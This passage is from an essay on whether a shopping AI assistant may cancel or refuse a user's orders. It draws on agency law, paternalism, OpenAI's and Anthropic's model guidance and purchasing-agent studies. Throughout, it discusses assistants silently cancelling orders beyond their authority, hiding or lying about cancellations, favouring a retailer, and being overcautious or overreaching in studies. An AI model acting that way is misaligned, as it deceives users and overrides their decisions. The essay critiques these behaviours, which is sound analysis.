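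A simpler rule for stopping a purchase follows from this. Let q be the chance that Ana wants the order to go through, L the loss to her if the assistant stops it by mistake, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the assistant stops the order without asking, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks and she answers in time, it avoids the mistake but always costs her c. It should therefore ask when

q × L > c

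Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering a question takes attention that Ana values at $1. Her assistant reorders a $14 bag of coffee each month, and this order would raise her spending from $390 to $404. There is a 20% chance that she would want the coffee anyway. If the assistant skips the order and tells her, a mistake causes her trouble she values at $2, because she can add coffee to her next shop. If it skips the order without telling her, a mistake means she finds an empty tin on Monday and spends $6 at a café.

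We can assume a 40% chance that she wants to keep the costume order, which fits the doubts about her instruction. If she learns of the cancellation on Wednesday, a mistake costs her $15 for a drive and a more expensive costume. If she doesn't learn of it, a mistake leaves her child without a costume on Friday, which she would have paid $60 to avoid.

| | Coffee, Ana told | Coffee, silent | Costume, Ana told | Costume, silent |
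|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that she wants it (q)** | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Loss from a mistake (L)** | $2 | $6 | $15 | $60 |
| **Expected loss (q × L)** | $0.40 | $1.20 | $6 | $24 |
| **Cost of asking (c)** | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| **Better choice** | Stop it | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The assistant should ask about the costume either way, because letting the order through silently is also worse than asking. If going over budget without knowing it would cost Ana $5, a 60% chance of that makes her average loss $3, which is still more than the cost of asking.

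The coffee is the more telling case, because the assistant may skip it without asking only if it tells Ana afterwards. Silence makes each mistake more harmful, though no more likely, because she can't fix an error she doesn't know about. A silent assistant would have to be more than 98% sure that Ana wanted the costume order stopped before cancelling was better than asking, compared with about 93% if it told her promptly.

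Not telling the user about a cancellation also makes the assistant's later decisions worse. LookOut kept learning by watching whether users went on to open their calendars. A shopping assistant that learned from objections would count no objection as approval, even if Ana had never heard of the cancellation.

Sometimes Ana won't answer. When LookOut got no answer, it waited for a while and then withdrew without changing anything. For an order Ana has already placed, changing nothing means letting it ship. If that is a mistake, it is usually easier to fix than a wrong cancellation, because she can still return the costume. Horvitz also recommends that an unsure program do less, but do it correctly. By that principle, a short hold is better than a cancellation, provided the hold ends in time for delivery.

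The calculation has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to supply the numbers, and a company may rate interruptions as a bigger nuisance than its customers do. LookOut let users set the thresholds for asking and acting, and Ana could similarly tell her assistant to ask before it stops anything over $20. Second, the calculation can only be used to choose among acts that she has authorised, because Section 8.09 forbids an agent to go beyond its authority, even when the expected loss is small.

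### Whom the assistant serves

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the assistant uses its discretion for Ana's benefit. In agency law, section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency, and section 8.02 forbids using the position to gain a material benefit from a third party. An agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show harm. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but the agent must first disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or a specified type of act.

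A retailer's assistant has a conflict of interest. The retailer gains if its assistant treats the $400 as a hard cap when Ana orders the costume from a rival shop, but decides that costumes aren't household spending when she orders from the retailer itself. Either reading is reasonable enough that Ana would find it hard to prove bias from a single case. This concern is based on the retailer's incentives, not on any recorded incident.

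In experiments, AI shoppers have responded to things a shop controls. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where three AI models chose among eight products on a page. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect.

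A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. This is evidence against the simple fear that advertisers can get an assistant to choose their products just by paying for a label. But an "Overall Pick" label, which a shop awards, raised the chance from 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%.

The experiments measured what the models bought, not what they cancelled, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Allouah and colleagues found that one update switched a model's preference from the bottom row to the top, so the exact figures won't apply to current assistants. They also found that the latest models tested made almost no mistakes when the instruction set a clear price limit for a single product, which is more relevant to Ana's budget. Position and labels affected choices when the instruction was just to pick something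 good. If budgets work the same way, outside influence would matter most in the questions Ana left open.

Being notified gives her some protection here too. She can't learn much from one cancelled costume, but if the assistant messages her about every cancellation, she can check after a few months whether the cancelled orders all came from rival shops. She could also compare the cancelled orders with the over-budget orders that went through.

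Even a loyal assistant would have no general permission to do what is good for Ana. DeMott distinguishes an agent, who extends the principal's reach, from fiduciaries who take a person's place and act in that person's best interests. Ana's budget may authorise an assistant to hold her to a limit she chose, but an assistant that stops the costume purchase because it calculates she would be better off with the $30 needs a different justification.

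## The view that an assistant may protect users from overspending

Someone can defend cancelling Ana's costume for her own good without showing that she allowed it. They can argue that people often regret purchases, that software can sometimes predict this regret before an order ships, and that losing a $30 costume matters less than keeping a family out of debt. Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. Many people resent it, but governments defend seatbelt laws and compulsory pension contributions in much the same way.

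### What choice engines would do

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied this argument to AI in several papers. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", tools that recommend options based on what people say about their circumstances and preferences. A laptop buyer might specify a maximum price of $1,200, a maximum weight of three pounds and a battery life of eight hours, and get a few models that fit. Sunstein hopes that such tools can also make up for missing information and predictable errors of judgement. These lead people to impose costs on their future selves, which he calls internalities.

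His case rests largely on the differences between people. He cites evidence that calorie labels influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, so the labels may not reach the diners who need them most. In a study of graphic warnings on sugary drinks, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A choice engine could treat people individually, warning a shopper who is about to miss the rent and leaving alone one who can easily afford to go $18 over budget.

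Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. A mild one might recommend an option or set a default. A moderate one puts up obstacles, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one forbids a choice or makes it very difficult. Ana's assistant would be mildly paternalistic if it showed her that she had $12 left, moderately paternalistic if it made her confirm an order that would bring her monthly total to $418, and highly paternalistic if it cancelled the order.

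Sunstein's argument gives little support to cancelling an order for a costume. He wants choice engines to preserve a good deal of freedom, though he treats this as a presumption that large and widespread errors can overcome. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the case for bans and mandates is stronger when all or most people make mistakes. When people differ, he often prefers nudges, which steer people without removing any option. Households differ widely in what they can afford and what they need, so his reasoning favours warning Ana about the $418 rather than cancelling her order.

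Critics object even to the gentler versions. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), points out that a choice engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. In practice, the engine determines what counts as a bias. For example, when the assistant infers a limit from the months when Ana spent little, it treats those months as her real preference and the costume as a lapse. But she may have spent little because she was going through a hard time that is now over.

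The reply also argues that people who hand over their choices get worse at choosing. It cites a study in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. Schoolwork is very different from household shopping. A budget warning would also still leave Ana to decide. A silent cancellation would teach her nothing, because she would never find out that she had overspent.

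### Soft and hard paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only for their own good. Some unwanted cancellations aren't paternalistic in this sense. A retailer's assistant that cancels orders from rival shops is serving the retailer, and an assistant that a user has allowed to cancel their orders is acting with consent. Not telling the user makes the interference worse, since Dworkin also counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference.

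Paternalists disagree about when such interference is justified. Soft paternalists would interfere only if a choice is not properly voluntary or informed, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would sometimes interfere even when the choice is voluntary and informed. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might not.

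Ana may not know that the costume takes her total over $400, so a soft paternalist could accept a short hold on the order. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes a similar rule from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, which lets the state prevent self-harming conduct only if it is "substantially nonvoluntary" or if a temporary intervention is needed to check whether it is voluntary. But unlike Mill's bystander, the assistant can explain the danger. Once Ana has seen the total, a soft paternalist has to respect her decision.

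Soft paternalism therefore supports holding the order and asking her. It can't support a silent cancellation, because the assistant never finds out whether she knew. Anyone who defends one has to be a hard paternalist and believe that an assistant may overrule an informed adult about $30.

A defender might reply that the assistant only holds Ana to her own goal. Some paternalists accept interference with a person's means but not with their ends. They would make someone who values safety above convenience wear a seatbelt, but not someone who values the wind in their hair more than safety. The reply is partly convincing if Ana set the $400 limit herself. But she has two goals, staying under $400 and having a costume by Friday, and only she can say which matters more. If the assistant inferred the limit, it may be holding her to a goal she never had.

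### Two judgements of the same purchase

Hard paternalists need a reason to think that informed adults still choose badly. Sunstein mostly relies on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present and too little to the future. He calls the future "Laterland", a country that people aren't sure they will ever visit.

Suppose an item is worth 80 to a shopper now and costs 100 later, when the credit card bill arrives. The shopper gives anything that happens later only 0.7 of its full weight. At the moment of purchase, the sum is

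80 − (0.7 × 100) = 80 − 70 = 10

The purchase looks like a gain of 10, so the shopper buys. If the same person had thought about it a month earlier, both the item and the bill would have been in the future, and both would have had the lower weight:

(0.7 × 80) − (0.7 × 100) = 56 − 70 = −14

When planning ahead, the shopper expects a loss of 14. By the time of purchase, the item is the same and the shopper has learned nothing new, but the pleasure is close and the bill is still not due for some time.

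Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether buyers consider future costs. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues of car sales after a correction to misstated fuel economy figures. Buyers treated $1.00 of future fuel costs as equivalent to only $0.16 to $0.39 on the price of the car. Other studies he cites found that buyers switch to different cars when petrol prices change, which suggests that many of them think ahead. All of this research measured what people bought, and none of it examined cancellations.

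Paternalists usually want the assistant to serve the user's planning self, because the planner's judgement is steadier and the shopper will still have to pay after the pleasure is over. Sunstein assumes that a rational person considers their whole life, discounting the future modestly because they might die before it arrives and because money can earn interest. He admits that this depends on seeing someone as the same person over time. Someone who sees a life as a series of separate selves may not believe that today's shopper owes next year's shopper much consideration.

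The case for following a shopper's choice at the time of purchase, rather than an earlier budget, is that the shopper may know more by then. When Ana set her budget in January, she didn't know her child would need a costume in October. Sunstein points out that people can also be too patient, putting off good things until they have lost the chance. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he says nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". That test doesn't settle which choice the assistant should follow, because shoppers' judgement depends on when they are asked.

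An order doesn't show whether the buyer is biased, either. If the item were worth 105 instead of 80, the same shopper would see a gain of 35 at the moment of purchase and a gain of 3.5 when planning ahead. Buying it would be right by both judgements, but the assistant would see the same order. Opponents of paternalism emphasise this problem. In Sunstein's summary of one of their arguments, people who eat brownies and fudge may simply like them.

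The costume is a poor example of present bias. Most of its value comes on Friday, so if Ana pays today by debit card, the bias should make her less keen to buy it. If she gives future value a weight of 0.7, a costume worth $40 on Friday counts for $28 today, less than its $30 price. If she buys it anyway, either she isn't that biased or the costume is worth more than about $43 to her.

### Limits people set for themselves

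A shopper who expects the two judgements to conflict can decide in advance which one to follow and set a limit that binds their later choices. This is called precommitment. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without being able to steer towards them.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested how many people would accept a limit of this kind. They designed a savings account for a bank in the Philippines that blocked withdrawals until a set date or until the client had saved a set amount. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, asking how they would choose between money sooner and money later. A month later they offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28.4%) opened one.

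Because the account was offered at random, researchers could compare people who were offered it with people who weren't, which is fairer than comparing keen savers with everyone else. In Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods, such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances, if they had been offered the account than if they hadn't. A temporary limit on spending seems to have helped them buy what they wanted.

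Gambling blocks are closer to what a shopping assistant might do, because they stop individual payments. A customer switches the block on, and the bank declines card payments to businesses it recognises as gambling firms. To gamble again, the customer has to switch the block off and, at many banks, wait. Starling Bank's *Gambling help and support* gives the wait as 48 hours. Barclays chose a 72-hour wait after customers told it that a delay helped, according to GamCare's *Barclays Introduces 72 hour Delay to Gambling Block Feature*. Nikki Bond, who works on gambling harm at the UK charity Money and Mental Health, reports that customers of Monzo, an app-based bank, can choose a delay of 24 hours to 364 days.

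The delay matters because a customer who can remove a block instantly can do so while tempted. Money and Mental Health compared eight firms that offered blocks and found that five had a delay. It described the other three blocks as more like a light switch than a lock. In the worked example, a shopper who has to wait can no longer get the item's value of 80 immediately. With the purchase delayed, the item counts for 56 and the bill for 70, so the shopper may well decide not to buy it.

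There is less evidence that blocks and limits reduce harm. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes the research on gambling tools as mixed but generally positive. Systematic reviews have not found strong evidence that deposit limits alone reduce harm. In a survey by the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, 80% of people who used such tools had cut back on the time or money they spent gambling. However, people who switch on a block may have already decided to gamble less, and some get round it by using another account or payment method.

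The same report describes a trial of messages promoting these tools. It involved 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had spent at least £150 on gambling within 30 days. Some received a message about the bank's free blocks and spending limits, some received one asking how much they thought they spent, and a control group received nothing. Although 64% of those who got a message opened it, only 1.1% of the first group and 0.8% of the second set up a block or limit, compared with 1.0% of the control group. Over the next 11 weeks, weekly gambling deposits were 1.2% lower with the first message and 3.0% lower with the second, but both differences could easily have been due to chance. The trial tested the messages, so it doesn't show whether the blocks themselves work.

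### Why a chosen limit does not justify an unchosen one

People asked for the savings account and the gambling blocks that stop them from using their money. We can't infer from either how people respond to cancellations they never asked for, and there are good reasons to expect them to respond differently.

In the Philippines, 508 of the 710 people who could have opened the account did not. Some may have doubted that they would stick to the plan, and others may have wanted access to their savings in an emergency. An assistant that imposed a similar limit on everyone would include these people, and the experiment gives no reason to think they would be better off.

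People who precommit also choose terms that suit them. One Monzo customer may want a day's delay and another a year's. An assistant that infers a limit has to guess the terms from past spending, which is a poor guide to what someone can afford. The Behavioural Insights Team reports from bank data that some people can afford to gamble heavily while others spend less and still exceed their means, and the same is surely true of spending on costumes and groceries.

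A limit may also work partly because the customer knows about it. A customer who switched on a gambling block can recognise a declined payment as the result of their own decision. If Ana never asked for a limit, she is more likely to see a missing order as the shop's mistake and place it again.

Ana's budget falls in between, because she chose the amount but never agreed to be locked into it. When she sets the budget, the assistant could offer to lock it and ask how long she should have to wait before removing the lock. If she accepted, cancelling an order that exceeded the budget would be a service she had asked for.

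A paternalist can reply that if only about 1% of heavy gamblers set a voluntary limit when their bank suggests it, most of those at risk go unprotected. That is a fair worry, but low take-up may be partly due to design. The Behavioural Insights Team recommended letting customers set blocks and limits in the app without contacting staff. Starling's block is already in its app, and Finextra's *Starling adds 'positive friction' to gambling block* reports that 17% of the bank's retail customers were using it when the bank introduced the delay. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Starling counted everyone with the block switched on and the trial counted new users over a few weeks. There is still some reason for a company to try making limits easy to set before it imposes them.

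Some people would also rather not decide at all. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, another of Sunstein's papers, argues that forcing them to choose is paternalistic. Ana might be glad to hand over the whole household budget, including the power to cancel her orders. But the assistant would need some evidence that she prefers not to choose.

### Whether protection can be silent

Someone who thinks an assistant may stop Ana from overspending still has to explain why it shouldn't tell her. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it could not or would not defend openly to its own citizens. Applied to a company, the principle would rule out secret cancellations unless the company could tell customers, "We cancel some of your orders without telling you, because we think you can't afford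 them." If the company expects most customers to respond by switching the feature off, it has a good reason not to build it.

The principle rules out less than it seems to, because a rule can be public while the acts under it stay secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police operation against the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the operation, but the police can still openly defend a rule that allows surprise operations. A shopping company could likewise announce that its assistant sometimes cancels orders without telling the user, and then let it do so. A rule as vague as the "financial goals" clause in the imagined terms of service would also satisfy the principle easily.

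However, silent cancellations differ from police raids. The police hide their plans from people they are working against, whereas the assistant is supposed to be working for Ana. A raid also stops being secret when the police arrive, but Ana may never learn that the assistant cancelled her order.

The best defence of cancelling a purchase secretly is that telling the user may defeat the protection. If Ana hears about the cancellation, she can buy the same costume from another shop within a minute. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick similarly argued that an act could be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, because of how other people would react. A paternalist who cares only about results would rather the assistant secretly save a user $30 than warn the user and have the money spent anyway.

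But if Ana reorders after seeing that her spending for the month has reached $418, her decision is informed. The protection fails only in that she disagrees with it. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Luban suggests that a rule's failure when made public counts against it only if people have morally good grounds for resisting it. Ana would have such grounds, since she is spending her own money on a costume her child needs.

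Telling people about an influence also doesn't always weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default, the option that applies unless a person picks another, worked just as well when people were told that it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. People can leave a default in place by doing nothing, so the study is weak evidence of how they would react to a cancelled order. Gambling blocks are better evidence that protection can be open. The customer knows about the block, and the delay still makes it hard to give in to an impulse. An assistant could also use an announced delay to slow Ana down, provided she has agreed to one.

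### Compulsive buying and suspected scams

The cases that most trouble opponents of paternalism involve people who are about to do themselves serious harm. Suppose Ana tries to send $300 to a fake shop for a games console. An assistant that always carried out her orders would help a thief rob her, which hardly anyone would want. Soft paternalism explains why the assistant may stop the payment. Like the man at the bridge, Ana doesn't know the danger, and she has agreed only to buy a console, which the shop will never send.

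The assistant only suspects a scam, and a small honest shop with a clumsy website can look much like a fake one, so it should hold the payment and tell Ana why it suspects a scam. This may not be enough if a scammer is on the phone telling her to ignore warnings. A soft paternalist could then let the assistant extend the hold for a day, even if she insists on paying, because her insistence rests on the scammer's lies. The assistant should still tell her about the hold. If the payment just disappears, she may assume that her card has failed and send the money by bank transfer, which the assistant can't stop.

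Compulsive buying is a harder case because the buyer may not lack information. A person can know the total, expect to regret the purchase and still feel unable to stop. Feinberg's rule might permit interference if the choice isn't substantially voluntary, but an assistant can't establish that from a list of orders. Someone who makes twenty purchases in one night could be buying compulsively or furnishing a new flat.

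If the person asked for a spending lock during a calmer week, the assistant can enforce it. Otherwise, soft paternalism allows at most a temporary hold. The person might release the hold and spend their rent money anyway, and anyone who rejects hard paternalism has to accept that this will sometimes happen. A hard paternalist would refuse the order outright, which could prevent real damage but would also block people who are just furnishing a flat. Even then, cancelling without telling the user would be a poor way to help, because a compulsive buyer whose parcel doesn't arrive can order the item again elsewhere and won't see a record of stopped orders that might persuade them to get help.

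Telling the buyer can also cause harm. The Behavioural Insights Team notes that promoting safer-gambling tools can increase guilt or distress among people who are already struggling, and that many people see using one as an admission that they have a problem. A message about a held order can avoid some of this distress by giving the total and explaining how to release the order, without suggesting that the buyer is ill.

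## The view that an assistant may refuse if it says so

On this view, the assistant doesn't need Ana's permission to refuse to order the costume, but it must tell her in time for her to get one somewhere else. Similarly, a pharmacist who won't fill a prescription can say so at the counter, and the customer can take it to another pharmacy. It would be much worse for the pharmacist to accept the prescription, throw it away and let the customer wait at home for a delivery, because the customer wouldn't know to look elsewhere.

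The view has some practical appeal. The assistant doesn't have to work out whether a costume counts as household spending, because Ana can correct it if it gets this wrong. The view also lets companies set their own limits. A company may not want its assistant to buy fireworks, and few people would say it needs Ana's consent to that policy.

But the view works better for declining an order than for cancelling one. The pharmacist's right to refuse to supply pills does not include a right to take them back from the customer's house. Likewise, an assistant needs authority to cancel Ana's order, even if it tells her.

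### What a responsible refusal requires

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a machine should refuse a command. It is a position paper with no experiment, and none of its examples involves a purchase. Most are about robots, such as a guide dog that won't lead its owner in front of a car running a red light.

They point out that it is easy to build a machine that refuses, since it only has to ignore its user. A responsible machine acknowledges the command, says that it refuses and justifies the refusal. The user then needs a way to override the refusal and have the override hold. To use it, the user shows that they have the authority and accepts liability for the result.

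Whether the user may override a refusal depends on the machine's reason for it. Users can insist if the command is unethical, illegal or dangerous only to themselves, but not if the task is impossible or would endanger other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. The paper is inconsistent about danger to the user, because it also says the guide dog's owner should have no choice. Ana should be able to override the assistant either way, because going $18 over budget is much less serious than walking in front of a car.

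The example closest to hers is a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. Slavkovik and colleagues call this a clash of autonomy and rank it among the refusals a person has most reason to reject.

They also want designers to consider liability and security. If Ana overrides the assistant and her rent payment bounces, she bears the loss, as she would if she had bought the costume in a shop. The paper covers who is liable when a user overrides a refusal, but not who should pay when the refusal itself was a mistake. Security matters because an override bypasses a safeguard. A fingerprint check would stop Ana's child from pressing the button on her unlocked phone, but it wouldn't stop a scammer from talking Ana into pressing it.

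### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and in other developers' products built with them. Its rules for agents, which apply directly to purchases, require the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and before booking anything the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit.

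The assistant must then keep to what they agreed, even if going further "seems to be in the user's best interest". Under this rule, it couldn't cancel Ana's order for her own good unless the agreement allowed cancellations. But the rule has a gap, because the product's developer can also approve a wider scope.

OpenAI also tells its models to keep side effects to a minimum and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. Its list of side effects includes ticket purchases but not cancelled orders. In the nearest example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to show the user the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. By the same reasoning, an assistant should hold Ana's order rather than cancel it.

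Under the Spec's honesty rule, deliberately withholding information counts as lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding, and the assistant should be open about actions that a reasonable user might find surprising. The rule surely covers a cancelled costume order. But developers can override it with an explicit instruction, so a retailer could tell its assistant not to mention cancellations. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

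If a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user who has said that saving for a home is a priority asks for a resignation letter. The assistant mentions the savings goal and suggests alternatives before drafting the letter. For Ana, this leads to the same short hold that soft paternalism allows.

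OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules for agents to September 2025. Later entries, the most recent from August 2026, list no changes to those rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its general-access Claude models, says that Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should be open about not helping. It compares this to being a "transparent conscientious objector". An army can plan without an objector who tells it that he won't fight, but not if he secretly fires over the enemy's heads while his comrades rely on him.

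Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. In its programming examples, if Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This extends easily to shopping, where Claude would tell Ana that she was going over budget and leave her order alone.

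Slavkovik and colleagues would require the assistant to give a reason for refusing, but Anthropic would not. For a single purchase, Ana can do without the reason, because "I'm not going to order this" is enough for her to know to try another shop. She needs the reason if the same rule will apply again next month, particularly if the assistant inferred that rule.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests to measure how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. Neither document applies to an assistant that runs on another company's model.

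### When silence deceives

People stay silent about most of what they know without deceiving anyone. A stranger who sees Ana waiting at an out-of-service bus stop and says nothing may be unkind, but he hasn't deceived her. Thomas Carson, in *Lying and Deception* (2010), argues that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows that a client could claim an exemption but doesn't mention it, so the client naturally concludes that there is nothing to claim.

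Ana's assistant is more like the tax adviser than the stranger. She has a confirmation email and relies on the assistant to report problems, so she reasonably believes the costume is coming. The assistant knows it isn't, because it cancelled the order.

Even if deception requires an intention and software has none, the company that built the assistant does have intentions. If it chose not to notify customers and knew what they would believe, it deceived Ana through the assistant. If it designed a notice but a fault stopped the message from going out, her child still has no costume, but nobody deceived her.

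If the assistant never places an order, its silence deceives Ana only if she has reason to think the order exists. A customer waiting for a discount expects to hear nothing for months, so silence misleads them only if the price has dropped and the assistant has decided not to buy. If Ana asks for the costume and the assistant replies "I'll take care of it", the assistant is in the same position as the neighbour who agreed to fetch the costume.

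The confirmation was accurate when Ana received it, but the assistant made it false by cancelling the purchase. This gives the assistant a stronger duty to correct her belief than if it had merely noticed someone else's mistake.

If the assistant cancelled the costume and then told Ana it was on its way, it would be lying. A lie is worse than silence here because it also defeats her attempts to check. If the assistant only keeps quiet, she can still ask on Thursday where the parcel is and get a true answer. In a passage on confidential information, OpenAI similarly prefers refusing to answer over a lie of omission, and a lie of omission over a false statement. Muse's message about the failed hotel payment was a false report of the opposite kind.

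### What a good notice contains

A notice is a message that tells the user what the assistant stopped, why, and what the user can do about it. Suppose the assistant cancels Ana's order at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and the shop accepts orders for Friday delivery until 6 p.m. that day. A good notice, sent immediately, might read:

> Your shopping assistant cancelled your $30 costume order at 10 a.m. today. The costume will not arrive on Friday. The shop will refund your $30.
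>
> In January you asked the assistant to keep household spending under $400 a month. You have spent $388 this month, and the costume would bring the total to $418. The assistant counted it as household spending.
>
> To get the costume by Friday, reorder before 6 p.m. today.
>
> Buttons: Reorder now / Don't count costumes / Never cancel my orders

The first paragraph covers what the assistant stopped. It names the assistant because Ana might otherwise blame the shop. It uses the word "cancelled" because she might leave a vaguer message, such as "there is an update to your order", unread until the weekend. It also corrects her false belief that the costume will be there on Friday.

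The second paragraph gives the rule and the figures, so Ana can check the sum. It also shows that the assistant had to interpret her instruction. If she thinks of costumes as a school expense, she can see where she and the assistant disagree. If the assistant had inferred the limit, the paragraph would need wording like "You have not set a limit. The assistant estimated $400 from your recent spending." She could then delete the limit as well as reorder the costume.

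Ana can see from the deadline how long she has to act. A message at 10 a.m. gives her eight hours, but the same message at 5:55 p.m. would be accurate and almost useless. If she usually reads her messages in the evening, the assistant can expect her to miss the deadline and should not cancel the order.

"Reorder now" lets her reverse the decision, but it has to exempt the new order from the budget rule, because the total will still be $418 and the assistant would otherwise cancel that one too. For future orders, "Don't count costumes" corrects the assistant's interpretation, and "Never cancel my orders" takes away its power to cancel.

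A button to restore the order won't help if the costume has sold out in the meantime. Holding the order instead avoids this problem if the shop keeps the item reserved, and the notice can be gentler: "This order will bring your monthly total to $418. It will ship at 6 p.m. unless you cancel it." Ana then gets her costume even if she never reads the message.

The notice contains no money-saving advice and no offer of a cheaper costume. A retailer would be tempted to add an offer of its own, which would give it a reason to cancel orders from other shops.

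### The objection that notices nag or shame

A user who gets a message about every skipped bag of coffee will soon stop reading them and may miss the one about the costume. The assistant can send fewer messages without hiding anything. If Ana agrees, it could list small skipped purchases in a weekly summary and send a separate notice only when waiting for the summary would cause her a problem. The costume needs its own message because a summary on Sunday would come too late.

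A notice worded "You have already overspent this month. Do you really need this?" is less informative than the figures in the model notice and more insulting. OpenAI tells its models not to be persistent or argumentative when they point out a conflict with a user's goals, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid faults such as moralising and condescension. An assistant that follows this guidance would state the total once and, if Ana reorders, place the order without asking her to explain herself.

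Even a tactful message can embarrass someone if other people hear or see it. If a voice assistant announces in the kitchen that Ana can't afford a costume, it humiliates her in front of her child. The assistant should send the details privately to her phone.

The owner who asked for a beer would be humiliated to hear the robot's reason for refusing, especially in front of guests. Under Anthropic's rule, the robot can say that it won't bring the beer without saying why, and the owner could ask for the reason later, in private. Embarrassment is therefore a reason to be careful about where and how the assistant explains a refusal, but it doesn't justify hiding the refusal.

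### The objection that refusal still limits the user

An open refusal can still leave Ana without a costume. Suppose the notice arrives at 10 a.m., but she can reverse the cancellation only by filling in a form and waiting two days for a reply. The company has been honest, but she has still missed her Friday deadline. An undo button hidden four menus deep has much the same effect on anyone who gives up looking for it.

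Slavkovik and colleagues require an override for a refusal like this but don't say how quick or easy it must be. One reasonable standard is that reversing the refusal should take no more effort than placing the order did, and should take effect before the deadline. If Ana ordered the costume with one tap, one tap should restore the order. A longer wait is acceptable if she chose it herself, as customers do when they switch on a gambling block.

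Buying elsewhere isn't always a realistic alternative to overriding the assistant's refusal. Ana can drive to a costume shop, but someone who is blind or housebound may depend on the assistant for most of their shopping. Other assistants may run on the same model and refuse the same things. The fewer alternatives a user has, the more an open refusal works like a ban, and the stronger the case for letting the user overrule it immediately.

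## Whether guessing or asking follows the user's wishes better

When an assistant sees that the costume will bring Ana's total to $418, it can guess whether she still wants it or ask her. The four views disagree about which it may do, but how easy each view is to defend depends on how often guesses and answers turn out to be right. The assistant can guess wrong because people differ, and it can also get a wrong answer if Ana taps a button without reading the question.

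Two studies from the second half of 2026 provide the best evidence. One compared what AI models did with what people said they would allow, and the other compared three ways of giving an assistant permission. Both mostly measured unwanted purchases and other actions nobody had requested. Neither had an assistant cancel an order the user had placed, so they apply to Ana's case only indirectly.

### How far sixteen models went

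Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan gave sixteen AI models the job of buying something for a shopper (*Preference Is Not Permission*, October 2026). Each model saw a card with the shopper's history, the product, its price compared with the shopper's limit, the returns policy and the stock level. The researchers began with a card on which everything favoured buying, then changed one or occasionally two details, for example by making the sale final or removing the information about how a shoe fits.

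Fifteen people judged 270 of these cases, 180 about clothes and 90 about hotels. They imagined being the shopper and chose the furthest step they would let the assistant take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Each case got four or five judgements. The researchers counted one step of overreach if the model bought when the person had chosen "confirm first", and one step of overcaution if it only asked when the person had chosen "buy automatically".

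The results depended heavily on the shopper's standing instruction. The researchers wrote five, ranging from asking the shopper if there was any doubt to just buying the best match. With the all-favourable card, the models bought 34% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 97% under the most permissive.

Under the two most cautious instructions, average overreach on the clothing cases was between 0.04 and 0.53 steps. Under the most permissive instruction, it exceeded 0.85 for four models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout, whose overcaution was at most 0.12. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overreached least but were the most overcautious, by up to 0.61 steps. Newer models have since come out, so the ranking matters less than the trade-off between buying too much and holding back when people would have let the model go ahead.

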